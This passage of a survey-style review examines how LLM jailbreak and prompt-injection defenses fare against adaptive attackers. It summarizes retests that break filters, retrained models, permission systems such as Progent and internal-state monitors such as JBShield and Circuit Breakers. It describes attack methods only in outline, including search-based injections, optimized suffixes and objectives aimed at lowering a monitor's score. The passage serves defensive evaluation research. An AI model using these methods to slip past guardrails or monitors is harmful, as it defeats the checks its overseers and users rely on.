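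Some papers also don't clearly distinguish repeated attempts from turns in a conversation. Zhang, Hu and colleagues model multi-turn attacks by letting the attacker refine the query for up to $E$ rounds. But rewording a refused request is different from spreading a request over several innocent-looking messages. A guardrail that reads one message at a time might handle reworded requests well but miss a request that is spread over several messages.

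### Where tests fall short of the stated attacker

DoubtProbe shows the gap within a single paper. Yin and colleagues define the attacker's goal as

$$\sup_Q \Pr\left[\text{DEF}(Q)=\text{Pass} \;\land\; \text{JUDGE}(R)=\text{True}\right]$$

Here $Q$ is a prompt, $R$ is the model's response, and $\sup_Q$ is the highest probability that any prompt can reach. The attacker therefore gets the best possible prompt that both passes the defense and draws a harmful answer.

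The main experiments used about 3,700 prepared prompts. Averaged over nine sets of prompts, DoubtProbe cut the attack success rate from 23.7% to 3.3%, while blocking 1.9% of harmless requests. But many of the prompts rarely worked even against the undefended model. One set of 100 handwritten jailbreaks never succeeded, and two sets of GCG prompts succeeded 7% of the time, so a score of 0% on those sets is weak evidence for the defense. On a set of role-play prompts that did work, 24.9% still got through DoubtProbe.

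Yin and colleagues then ran three automated attacks live against the defended system, so that each could revise its prompts after a refusal. Their success rates on 100 harmful goals were 4%, 10% and 22%. The 10% belongs to PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the prompt after each failure. Prepared PAIR prompts had succeeded only 4.9% of the time. (This comparison is rough, since there were only 82 prepared prompts and the live test used a looser threshold for success than the attack's own stopping rule.)

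The paper calls these three attacks adaptive, and they do adapt to feedback. But they are general-purpose methods from earlier work and weren't designed to get past DoubtProbe's two checks, so even the 22% is a lower bound for an attacker who has read the paper.

The SelfGrader paper has a gap between the access its threat model allows and the attacks it tests. The threat model includes an attacker who can compute gradients, and by default the guardrail runs on the same model it protects, so this attacker could also follow gradients through the guardrail. The paper does test a random search for suffixes that make the guardrail approve the prompt, which never succeeded. This is a better test than most papers run. However, GCG, the only gradient-based attack the paper names, is grouped with the standard attacks rather than the adaptive ones.

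Xu and colleagues also allow a white-box attacker. They measure a defense by the relative reduction in attack success, $(\alpha - \alpha_d)/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the success rate without the defense and $\alpha_d$ the rate with it. The best defense was Hidden State Guard, a classifier that reads a model's internal states as the model processes a prompt. On both models tested, it cut success by more than 96% for 11 of the 13 attacks. The exceptions were a multi-turn attack (reductions of 32% and 46%) and one that translates the request into other languages (20% and 49%).

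An attacker with the weights could try to make a harmful prompt's internal states look harmless, but none of the 13 attacks was designed to do this. *Revisiting JBShield* cites work by Bailey and colleagues in which attacks that did this got past other defenses that read internal states. The 11 good results are therefore informative about attackers who ignore the monitor, but not very informative about the white-box attacker in the threat model.

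Niloy and Rahaman's study has the simplest mismatch between the attacker described and the attacker tested. Their attacker can "iterate across multiple queries", but they ran each prompt once. Their best defense, a reminder in the system prompt to refuse harmful requests, reduced successful attacks on one model from 10 in 20 prompts to 2 in 20. From sampling error alone, the true success rate under that defense could be anywhere from about 3% to 30%. They also call the defense results provisional because the automated judge has known defects.

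Narisetty and colleagues assume an attacker who can optimize strings against the defense, but they tested a single handwritten template on a small model. The template succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the standard attacks. They say that an optimized attack "remains open".

### Reasons for assuming a narrow attacker

Yin and colleagues used static prompts in their main tests "for fair cross-method comparison". This is reasonable because it keeps differences in attackers' effort from affecting the results, but the same prompts may not be as hard for one defense as for another. A filter trained on a public jailbreak collection has an advantage if the test draws on that collection, and its ranking may change once attackers adapt.

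Other papers defend their assumptions as realistic. *AISA* (2026), another jailbreak defense, includes attackers with enough computing power to run white-box attacks on other models, but describes users who write their own prompts or copy them from forums as "the most common and low-effort situation". This seems plausible for a public chatbot, though the most common attackers may not be the ones who do the most harm. Niloy and Rahaman likewise call text-only access realistic for models behind an interface. The seven models they tested have public weights, so their assumption fits attackers who use a hosted service but not everyone who can obtain the model.

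Luo and Han cite practical query costs and the risk of detection as reasons to limit attempts, and give every attack in a group the same budget for fairness. They also argue that attacks from the text-only, single-turn setting "remain applicable in less restrictive ones", which is true because an attack that works with little access also works with more. Results for defenses don't carry over in the same way. A test in the restricted setting can expose a bad guardrail, but a guardrail that passes may still fail against a stronger attacker.

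### How common static tests are

Nasr and colleagues say that reusing fixed attack prompts is "now common practice" and cite eight works that do it. They think adaptive evaluation of LLM defenses is in a worse state than adversarial machine learning was a decade ago. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) names four prompt-injection defenses whose evaluations left out adaptive attacks. These are lists of examples, whereas Tramèr and colleagues made a rough count for image defenses.

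Narisetty and colleagues write that most of the headline numbers for agent defenses like Progent come from fixed sets of injections. Progent's reported reduction from 39.9% to 1.0%, for example, is on AgentDojo, a standard benchmark. This claim holds up better than the one in their abstract, that designers validated every defense of this type "only on *static* benchmarks". The body of their paper shows that Progent's own designers attacked the language model that writes its permission rules, and that another group retested Progent and a similar system, CaMeL, on harder tasks.

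Surveys rarely cover the attacker that defenses assume. Xu and colleagues tabulate 20 defenses, but the table's access column lists the access the defender needs. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in an earlier survey also titled *SoK*, sort guardrails along six dimensions, none of which describes the attacker. They do note that designers often tailor guardrails to particular attacks, mainly single-turn ones.

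### The August 2026 audit

Pratap and colleagues deliberately chose a weak attacker who can only send prompts, doesn't know which defense is in place, and uses publicly available material. They argue that if a defense's preconditions fail even against off-the-shelf prompts, its designers can't blame the failure on an unusually clever attacker. This reasoning is sound for a negative result.

Researchers identified the condition that each of six defenses relies on and predicted what the data would look like if fluent jailbreaks violated it. They fixed these predictions before inspecting the results. They ran 100 prompts, mostly from over 40 public sources such as Reddit, GitHub and Discord, on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. The prompts use role-play, invented scenarios and similar framing, so they have no odd suffix to find or delete. Llama Guard 3 judged the answers,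 and three people checked a subset.

Without any defense, 13.3% of the single-turn attacks succeeded. Five of the defenses faced these attacks:

| Defense | What it needs to be true of the attack | Mean attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 13.3% |
| SmoothLLM | Random character changes break it | 15.2% |
| Erase-and-Check | It sits in a short suffix | 13.2% |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | Masking words and having the model refill them removes it | 10.7% |
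| Semantic Smoothing | Paraphrasing removes it | 16.0% |
| Perplexity filtering | It reads as unusual text | 11.5% |

None of the five defenses helped much. The perplexity detector flagged none of the 3,000 records. The attack success rate was the same whether Erase-and-Check erased up to 10% or up to 50% of the prompt, as expected if the harmful meaning runs through the whole text. Self-Denoised Smoothing cut the success rate from 56% to 28% on one model, but on another the rate rose from 24% to 36%.

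The published guarantees apply only under conditions that fluent prompts don't meet, so these results don't contradict them. But the results show that those conditions exclude much of what people send.

The averages rest on less evidence than one would expect from 13,800 records. Four of the six models refused all 100 prompts without any defense, so nearly all the successes come from the other two, Phi-4 and Granite 4.1. The results are also noisy. As the audit describes it, Erase-and-Check can only block prompts, so it should not raise the success rate. Yet with this defense in place, the success rate on DeepSeek-R1 rose from 0 to 11%, probably because the model's answers or the judge's verdicts varied that much between runs.

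This weakens the audit's most striking claim, that SmoothLLM made Phi-4 less safe by raising its attack success rate from 24% to 38%. The difference has a p-value of about 0.03, uncorrected for the 30 combinations of model and defense in the audit.

The audit also did not measure how often most of the defenses block harmless requests. This could matter a lot for SmoothLLM, which stopped almost every attack but also refused 96% of harmless requests when Yin and colleagues ran it as a baseline. The two papers used different models, prompts and judges, so it is unclear why their results differ so much.

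The sixth defense, a sequential monitor, rereads the whole conversation after every turn and is meant to halt it before harm occurs. Pratap and colleagues tested it with requests split over four turns. Of 6,000 conversations, 2,526 (42.1%) ended in a jailbreak, and the monitor flagged only 306 (12.1%) of those. It also flagged 15.1% of the other conversations. Its designers had reported a 93% success rate on their own benchmark of split-up requests.

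The audit's implementation may explain part of this failure. The original paper did not specify how to combine evidence across turns, so Pratap and colleagues used a standard statistical rule, and half of their runs scored each turn by keywords alone. They also ran no multi-turn test without the monitor, so the 42.1% attack success rate does not show how much protection the monitor gave. That rate includes the 306 conversations the monitor flagged, and it would have been 37% if the monitor had halted all of them in time.

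## LLM defenses retested by attackers who adapt

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues retested 12 published LLM defenses, roughly as Tramèr and colleagues had done for image classifiers. Most of the defenses had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Nasr and colleagues put far more effort into attacking each one than those evaluations had, and they broke all 12, with success rates above 90% against most. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the paper later appeared at USENIX Security 2026, an academic security conference.

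### Four kinds of attacker

All the attackers repeatedly propose inputs, score how close each came to the goal, keep the best ones and use what they learned to propose the next batch. The gradient attacker is GCG. The reinforcement learning attacker is a language model that makes five attempts per session, runs 32 sessions per target, and trains on the results so that successful kinds of attempt become more likely. The search attacker keeps a pool of past attempts and has Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite them, using up to 800 queries per scenario. The human attackers were more than 500 people in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

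No defense faced all four:

| Attacker | Defenses attacked | Feedback after each attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | RPO | The model's loss and gradients |
| Reinforcement learning | RPO, Circuit Breakers, StruQ, Data Sentinel | The response, plus a score based partly on how probable the model found the attacker's target text |
| Search | The other eight | The agent's output and a rating from 1 to 10; for filters, also their verdict and confidence score |
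| People | The other eight | The agent's reasoning and actions, live, then whether the attack had worked |

The attackers also differed in what they knew. The reinforcement learning attacker received the method section of each defense's paper, while the competitors did not know that a defense might be in place.

Nasr and colleagues used existing benchmarks. They tested the two jailbreak defenses, RPO and Circuit Breakers, on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and tested StruQ and Data Sentinel on tasks from their designers' evaluations. The other eight defenses protected agents in AgentDojo, which simulates tools such as email and a travel site and counts an injection as successful if the agent carries out the planted task. Nasr and colleagues used 80 AgentDojo scenarios, each pairing a user's request with an attacker's goal.

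### Results by family

Three of the defenses retrain the model. Reinforcement learning attacks succeeded in every case against two of them, Circuit Breakers and StruQ. The paper on the third, MetaSecAlign, reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, but a search attack raised this to 96%. MetaSecAlign is a retrained version of Llama 3.3 70B, and search succeeded against the original model in 100% of scenarios. Retraining did slow the attacker, raising the median successful search from 14 queries to 37.

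The StruQ result doesn't depend on one method of attack. Narisetty and colleagues report that Jia and colleagues reached success rates of 80–100% against StruQ using gradient-based attacks.

Among the prompting defenses, RPO failed 96–98% of the time. It adds an optimized string to the prompt to make the model refuse jailbreaks. Attack success rates against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had been reported as low as 1%, but search-based attacks raised them to at least 95%. Of the four filters, Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor failed in at least 90% of scenarios, and PIGuard failed in 71%. Data Sentinel and MELON, which rely on hidden checks, also failed.

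The figures for filters, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching are for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper's appendix also has results for GPT-5 Mini, against which AgentDojo's standard fixed attack never succeeded, even without a defense.

| Defense | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Normal tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
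| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |

The fixed attack already succeeded against Spotlighting 28% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro, so part of the jump from the published 1% to 99% comes from the different model and test. The fairer comparison is 28% to 99%.

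The GPT-5 Mini results are more favorable to the defenses. Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defenses add no robustness. This fits the Gemini results, but on GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting cut the attack success rate from 75% to 47%. This evidence is limited because each figure comes from a single search per scenario, and the searches vary a lot from run to run. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, which seems likely, but they didn't test it.

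PIGuard was relatively successful, but it cut the share of normal tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%, as did Protect AI. It's unclear how robust PIGuard would remain if its operators set it to block fewer harmless inputs.

Automated scoring is another reason for some caution. In the StruQ experiments, when the attacker could choose its own target text, it learned to repeat a string many times, because language models tend to continue a repetition. This earned a high score but revealed nothing about the defense. The scores in the RPO and Circuit Breakers attacks included an automated judge's verdict, and an attacker who optimizes against a judge may fool the judge instead of the model. Nasr and colleagues raise this problem themselves. The problem matters less for AgentDojo, which checks what the agent did.

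### People against search

People and search both attacked 29 of the AgentDojo scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, whereas search succeeded in 69%.

This comparison favors the human participants because it counts a scenario as broken if any of them broke it. Up to about 500 people tried each scenario, while the automated search had only one run. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of the three broke 75% of them, and the other two did worse than the search. So an individual expert and an automated search were about equally effective here, and much of the human advantage came from the number and variety of participants.

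Most human attempts failed. Fewer than 1% of submissions succeeded when GPT-5 Mini had Spotlighting or Prompt Sandwiching. Someone eventually got through in every scenario, but a defender who measured success per attempt would still consider the result strong.

For some models, attacks succeeded more often with a defense than without one. With PromptGuard, 23.8% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded, compared with 9.3% without it. The filter probably didn't help the attackers. Different people may have entered the two challenges, or some may have reused successful attacks from one in the other. These rates are therefore a poor measure of how much a defense helps.

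The search mostly combined known tricks, such as encodings, other languages and text that imitates system messages. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy. Familiar methods defeated the defenses once they were tuned to the target.

### Which assumption made the difference

The results show that an attacker with good feedback and a large budget can usually defeat each of the 12 defenses. The attackers had more knowledge, feedback and computing power than those in the original evaluations, so the results don't show which advantage was decisive. The figures also can't be used to rank the defenses, because the attack success rates of 100% against Circuit Breakers and 71% against PIGuard come from different attackers, tasks and definitions of success.

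Some results help separate these factors. Search raised the success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 0% to 75% with no defense installed. The attacker could adapt only to the model, so this increase came from persistence and feedback. The competition also shows that an attacker doesn't need to know the defense, at least if they can watch the agent's reasoning.

Both the human attackers and the search attacker also had the advantage of knowing what the user would ask the agent to do, so they could write an injection for that request. A real attacker who plants text in a hotel review usually doesn't know who will read it or why.

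*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a much weaker attacker, who doesn't know which defense is in place or what the user will ask. The attacker learns only how many of the agents that read an injection obeyed it. A language model reviews the past attempts, guesses why they failed and writes a new one, six times in all. Even so, the attack success rate against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini rose from 0% to 28.0%. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, it rose only to 4.6%.

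Many of the successful injections looked like ordinary data instead of commands, so a filter trained to spot commands let them through. This worked best when users delegated the most. Attacks on GPT-4o-mini with PIGuard succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user's request specified the action and all its details, and 54.2% of the time when the user told the agent to do whatever a document said.

The same team then changed one assumption at a time for PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini:

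| Attacker | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Default: six rewrites, sees only the number of successes | 28.0% |
| Two rewrites | 26.0% |
| Twelve rewrites | 30.8% |
| Also sees why each attempt failed and the filter's scores | 23.4% |

Within this range, the number of rewrites made little difference. The attacker did worse with more information. Ma and colleagues think the rewriting model focused on getting past the filter, which made its injections less effective at directing the agent. With 389 test cases, a drop of this size could also be partly due to chance. Either way, giving an automated attacker the filter's scores doesn't guarantee a strong attack.

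Ma and colleagues describe the earlier study's attacker as white-box, with full knowledge of the defense, but most of the study's attackers had less knowledge or access than that. Only the attack on RPO used gradients, and the people who broke every scenario had no information about the defense.

Jain, Hartmann and Li's *Adaptive Adversaries* isolates the effect of repeated attempts more cleanly. The attacker sees how the defended agent responded and changes its approach in the next round, while the agent keeps no memory of earlier rounds. When only the attacker's first attempt counts, with the same scenarios, models and scoring, the success rate is 0–1%.

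Attacks labeled "adaptive" vary widely in effort. Meta's model card for the 8-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign reports success rates of 0.5% and 11.5% on two instruction-following benchmarks for attacks it labels adaptive. The 96% from the retest came from testing agents with the 70-billion-parameter version, so the results don't contradict each other. But a reader who saw only the model card might conclude that the defense had already withstood adaptive attackers.

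### Rules enforced outside the model

All 12 defenses rely on a model to recognize or resist hostile text. Other defenses assume that the model will sometimes obey an injection, so they use ordinary code to limit what the agent can then do.

In CaMeL, a well-known example, one language model sees only the user's request and writes a program that sets out the agent's steps. Another reads the untrusted data but can't call any tools. Before each tool call, code checks where the call's inputs came from. An email can therefore change the content of a summary, but can't add a step that forwards the inbox to a stranger. Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar systems out of their tests because attacks on them were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. They add that these systems suit only some tasks, and suggest testing them on tasks where the agent's next step has to depend on what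 it reads.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) is more flexible. It checks each action against a list of permissions, called a policy, which a language model writes after reading the user's task. The policy might allow Slack messages to Alice but to nobody else.

Some tasks need permissions that become clear only along the way, so the language model can propose a new policy after it reads a tool's output. That output may contain an injection. Let $A(P)$ be the set of tool calls that the current policy $P$ allows, and $P'$ the proposed policy. A solver, which is a program that decides logical questions exactly, checks whether

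$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

A new policy takes effect automatically if it adds no permissions. Otherwise, someone has to approve it. Even if an injection manipulates the model that writes the policy, the agent gains no new permissions without approval.

This guarantee depends heavily on whoever approves the expansions. To simulate a careless user, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically in their main experiments, so the 1.0% attack success rate they reported on AgentDojo is for Progent without its main guarantee. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion, the rate fell to 0%. Only 6% of updates needed approval, so the review took little effort on this benchmark.

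*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent still depends on a language model to ignore hostile instructions when it updates the policy. This is a serious problem if the system approves every expansion of the agent's permissions. Denying every expansion makes the problem much smaller, but the agent then can't finish tasks that turn out to need new permissions.

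### Adaptive tests of Progent and similar systems

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tested a handwritten injection that targets this update step. It presents the attacker's action as a routine part of the task so that the policy-writing model will permit it. They left expansions enabled, used the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B both as the agent and to write the policies, and ran the experiment three times.

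| AgentDojo area | No defense, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent clearly helped against the standard attack. The drop from 4.2% to 2.6% is weaker evidence that it resists adaptive attackers, since they could use the standard attack instead. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that disguising the injection made it less forceful, so the agent itself was less likely to obey. They didn't test the new injection on an undefended agent, so we don't know how well it works without a defense in place.

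The numbers of successes were also small. Over the three runs, the Slack rates correspond to 13 successes in 120 attempts for the standard attack and 5 in 120 for the adaptive one. In banking, the adaptive attack succeeded 8 times in 216 attempts and the standard attack 4 times. The workspace results don't measure Progent's effect because the agent ignored the injections there even without a defense.

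In this test, Progent also cut the share of user tasks that the agent completed under the standard attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task took about 15 times as many calls to a language model. A stronger model might have written less restrictive policies. The Progent paper's own adaptive tests used GPT-4o and, according to Narisetty and colleagues, found attack success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2% with little loss of usefulness.

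AutoDojo provides better evidence in one respect, because its attacker revises the injection in response to results. The attack succeeded against Progent 7.7% of the time on GPT-4o-mini, compared with 28.0% against PIGuard and 52.4% with no defense. But the attacker didn't know it faced Progent. Ma and colleagues also developed the injections against a cheaper policy-writing model than the one in the final test, so they call the result a lower bound.

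Their results suggest that the more a defense relies on a language model's judgment, the more an adaptive attacker gains. DRIFT, which asks a language model whether each instruction conflicts with the user's task, had its attack success rate rise from 2.6% to 6.4% on GPT-4o-mini. CaMeL and ROPE, which track where data came from, don't depend on how an injection is worded as long as their policies are correct. CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defenses overall. (Several of the AutoDojo researchers also developed ROPE.)

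This protection often makes agents much less useful, and a low attack success rate means little if the agent can hardly complete any tasks. On four of five models, CaMeL reduced the number of normal tasks that agents completed more than any other defense did. Progent reduced task completion by at most 7 percentage points on AgentDojo, but it did much worse on AgentDyn, a benchmark of more open-ended tasks. Agents with Progent completed fewer than 7% of normal tasks there, compared with 46.7% and 36.7% for the same two models without it. According to Ma and colleagues, *AgentDyn* (2026) found that agents with CaMeL completed none. *AgentDyn* concludes that nearly all defenses with near-perfect scores on earlier benchmarks struggle on its tasks.

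*Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) separates what code can guarantee from what can only be measured. In its system, code assigns each input a trust level based on its source, and only sufficiently trusted inputs can authorize an action. To prove that untrusted text can't authorize one, Shkolnikov checked 8,729 combinations of inputs and extended the result to inputs of any length. Adaptive attackers tried 12 times to trigger an action and failed each time, as the proof implies.

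The same system is also meant to stop untrusted text from taking over the agent's written answer, but there is no proof that it does. It resisted 94% of fixed attacks and 87% of adaptive ones. Each type of adaptive attacker was tested on only 30 scenarios, so the true rate for adaptive attacks could be anywhere from 70% to 95%, and it's unclear whether adapting helped. The successful attacks had limited effects. In one, the system answered a request for a summary with a haiku.

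### What these guarantees leave out

Guarantees of this kind cover only an agent's actions. They don't prevent an injection from making the agent give its user a misleading summary, and they don't address jailbreaks, where the harm is usually the text itself.

An attacker may also reach their goal through actions that the rules allow. If a user asks an agent to choose and buy a product, an attacker might use a product page to steer it toward their own. The agent is allowed to make that purchase, and Shi and colleagues explicitly exclude such attacks. Narisetty and colleagues didn't test an attack that uses only permitted actions either, but they name it as the next experiment.

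The difficulty is greatest when the user wants untrusted text to determine what the agent does. An agent asked to pay the bill in a file has to take the amount and payee from that file. If the rules forbid this, the agent can't do its job, and if they allow it, whoever writes the file can redirect the payment. The usual answer is to ask the user to confirm, but the attacker can then try to deceive the user, and people who see many such requests tend to approve them without much thought. Narisetty and colleagues consider this the deepest open problem for defenses of this type.

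The labels that record where data came from can also be wrong. Most systems trust whatever the user types, including text copied from a hostile page. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes a related gap in multi-agent systems, where a message from another agent can carry an injection directly to an agent's planning model. Even correct labels don't stop every leak. CaMeL's designers demonstrated two ways to extract information from their system indirectly, one of which uses errors that the attacker deliberately triggers.

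## Access to the model: weights, scores or text only

Researchers usually treat an attacker who has the model's weights as the strongest a guardrail can face. Having the weights can't make an attacker weaker, since the attacker can ignore them. But a white-box test can be weaker than a text-only test, because its result depends on how well the testers used their access. Attacks can also succeed without gradients, which Nasr and colleagues used against only one of the 12 LLM defenses they broke in 2025.

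### What each level of access provides

An attacker with the weights can compute the gradient, or slope, for every pixel of an image with one backward pass through the network.

An attacker who sees only scores can estimate the same slope by trial and error. They raise one input value $x_i$ by a small amount $h$, lower it by the same amount, and compare the scores $f$:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\approx\frac{f(x+h e_i)-f(x-h e_i)}{2h}$$

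Here $e_i$ is a vector that changes only that one value. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 by 32 pixels in three colors), so a full estimate takes 6,144 queries. Practical attacks save queries by estimating only part of the slope at each step. Even an attacker who sees only the top label can search along the boundary between two classes. Carlini and colleagues say that one such method, the Boundary Attack, often finds changes about as small as the best white-box attacks, but needs many more queries.

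Text-only access to a chatbot reveals more than label-only access to a classifier. A refusal may indicate which part of the request caused it, and a partial answer shows that the attack is making progress. The attacker can also create a score by having another language model rate each reply, as the search attacker in the 2025 retest did.

A system that reports only "blocked" or "not blocked" gives the attacker one bit per attempt, and some attackers get even less. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes "invisible" systems, whose ordinary users may not know whether, when or why the system reacted. One example is Facebook's spam detection, where a blocked spammer usually can't tell which of four layers of defense caught them, and the same post may get a different response another time. Prompt injectors are often in a similar position because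 the agent's answer goes to someone else.

### Permissions between text and weights

Apruzzese and colleagues complain that papers use "access" loosely. One paper describes an attacker with "no access to the target model" and "API access to the target model" in the same sentence. Apruzzese and colleagues ask researchers to specify which component the attacker can access and whether the attacker can read it or write to it. This matters for LLMs because a developer's account often comes with permissions that a chat window lacks.

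A formula from Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *TASO*, helps to show what these permissions are worth. It splits the chance of a successful jailbreak according to how the model's answer begins. Let $A$ be the event that it begins with words of agreement, such as "Sure", and $B$ the event that it begins with words of refusal:

$$\Pr(\text{success})=\Pr(A)\Pr(\text{success}\mid A)+\Pr(B)\Pr(\text{success}\mid B)$$

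The second term is usually small because a model that starts by refusing rarely goes on to comply. The attacker therefore mainly needs to raise $\Pr(A)$ without spoiling the rest of the answer.

| Permission | What it gives the attacker |
|---|---|
| Seeing token probabilities | They can see $\Pr(A)$ rise from, say, 0.01% to 1% while every visible reply is still a refusal |
| Writing the start of the answer ("prefilling") | $\Pr(A)$ becomes 1, so only the model's willingness to change course protects it |
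| Writing the system prompt | Their instructions arrive with the developer's authority |
| Fine-tuning through an interface | They change the model itself without ever seeing its weights |

Wang and colleagues report that OpenAI's API provided log probabilities for up to 20 tokens. The ChatGPT app doesn't show them, so an attacker's access can depend on the interface they use. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer has all four permissions. Hosted products give users different permissions, and companies can withdraw them at any time, so "black-box access" is an incomplete description unless the paper also names the interface and the date.

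Xu and colleagues' survey covers both black-box and white-box attackers but excludes fine-tuning and prefilling from its threat model. This is reasonable for an attacker with text-only access, but odd for a white-box attacker, who has the weights and could do both.

### Why a failed white-box attack proves little

Anyone who has the weights can ignore them and send text like everyone else. The attacks available with text alone are therefore a subset of those available with weights. If $s(a)$ is the success rate of attack $a$, then

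$$\max_{a\,\in\,\text{text only}} s(a)\;\le\;\max_{a\,\in\,\text{with weights}} s(a)$$

Carlini and colleagues hold that a defense robust to white-box attacks is also robust to black-box attacks, but not the other way around. A defense that works only while its weights stay secret may fail once they leak.

The best possible white-box attack is at least as strong as the best possible black-box attack, but the white-box attacks that researchers actually run can be weaker than black-box ones. Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) have these actual attacks in mind when they write in *Beware the Black-Box* that security against white-box attacks doesn't always imply security against black-box attacks in machine learning. A defense can pass a white-box test because it hides the gradient that the attack relies on, and still fail against an attacker who doesn't need the gradient.

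In one study, researchers attacked nine image defenses without using the weights. In their main method, the attacker has the defended classifier label a set of images, trains a copy on those labels, and prepares attacks on the copy. Seven of the nine defenses improved security by less than 25% compared with an undefended network. Tramèr and colleagues had also broken four of the nine, including k-Winners-Take-All and Ensemble Diversity, with white-box attacks, which do use the weights. Since only two of the nine defenses avoided the poor result in the first study, keeping the weights secret can have made at most two of these four effective.

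The inequality also assumes that the attacker has the weights of the whole system. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that someone who knows everything about a model but nothing about how the system prepares its inputs has only limited knowledge of the system. Likewise, an attacker who has a chatbot's weights but not those of the filter in front of it has white-box access to only part of the target.

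### Why gradients help less on text

The gradient predicts the effect of a very small change, but replacing one token with another is a large change, so the prediction is often wrong. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) calls optimization over discrete tokens "a central difficulty" for attacks on text.

GCG, the standard white-box attack on LLMs, therefore uses the gradient only to make a shortlist of promising replacements. It then runs the model on a sample of them and keeps the best. A common setting is 500 steps with 512 candidates each, or 256,000 evaluations to find one 20-token string. By comparison, the 250-step attack that cut Ensemble Diversity's accuracy to 10% needed 250 gradient computations per image.

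Even this effort covers very little of the search space. For a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{90}$ possible 20-token strings, and 640,000 ways to replace one token in any given string. GCG tries fewer than 0.1% of those replacements at each step.

GCG's objective is also imperfect because it covers only the probability that the answer starts with a chosen phrase, which is roughly $\Pr(A)$ in the formula above. Wang and colleagues give examples of answers that begin with "Sure" and then go off topic. They report success rates below 50% for many GCG-based methods on Llama-2 models.

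Nasr and colleagues call current gradient attacks on LLMs "still unreliable" and generally recommend attacks that work directly on text. A white-box test that uses only GCG, a gradient attack, may therefore be easier to pass than a text-only test with a good search attack or a few skilled human attackers.

Gradients can still be useful on discrete inputs. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) used a GCG-style attack on a malware detector and found that the gradient identified the important changes well. Trying more candidates per step helped only up to a point. An attacker without gradients could follow the same procedure with randomly chosen candidates, but would presumably need more evaluations.

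### Circuit Breakers under embedding-space access

Circuit Breakers retrains a model to disrupt the internal states that lead to harmful answers. Its original evaluation, in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), included white-box attacks on these states and on the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens.

An attacker with embedding-space access can give the model any input vector, whereas typed text can produce only the vectors that belong to tokens in the vocabulary. This makes the input continuous, so the attacker can use gradients much as they are used on images.

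Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, kept this access and improved the attack:

| Embedding-space attack | Mistral-7B with Circuit Breakers | Llama-3-8B with Circuit Breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| Better optimizer and starting point | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| Also checks 20 answers per request | 100% | 100% |

They did no further tuning. The last row partly reflects a larger budget, since the attack counts as a success if any of the 20 answers is harmful. But the first two changes alone, which didn't increase the budget, multiplied the success rate by about four or five.

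The same attack also succeeded 100% of the time on three ordinary models without Circuit Breakers, so the defense gave no measurable protection at this level of access. Schwinn and Geisler argue that the original figures should have looked suspicious because, in other domains, an attacker who can change a continuous input without limit always succeeds. They concede that this might not carry over exactly to LLMs.

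They call embedding-space access "unrealistically strong" for closed models and relevant mainly to open ones. Their result still turned out to be a good warning for companies with closed models, which might have dismissed it on those grounds. In the 2025 retest, the attacker who succeeded every time sent only ordinary text.

### JBShield under white-box access

JBShield monitors a model's internal states and computes one score for how toxic the request seems and another for how much it resembles a known type of jailbreak. It flags a prompt only if both scores exceed their thresholds. A fuller version also adjusts the internal states when it detects a problem.

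JBShield's designers reported that adaptive GCG attacks never succeeded against it on Llama-3-8B, but they didn't describe the attack's objective in detail or publish an implementation. In *Revisiting JBShield*, released in May 2026, Derya and Sunar ran their own test on the same model. Their attacker had full access to the model and the monitor but couldn't retrain anything. It could only add a suffix to each request, with at most 600 optimization steps per request.

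Standard GCG again failed to evade the monitor. Derya and Sunar then changed what the attack aimed for:

| Aim of the attack | Requests for which it produced a suffix | Successes in 100 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Weaken the model's tendency to refuse | 98 | 6 |
| Lower the monitor's toxicity score | 94 | 47 |
| Both | 88 | 47 |

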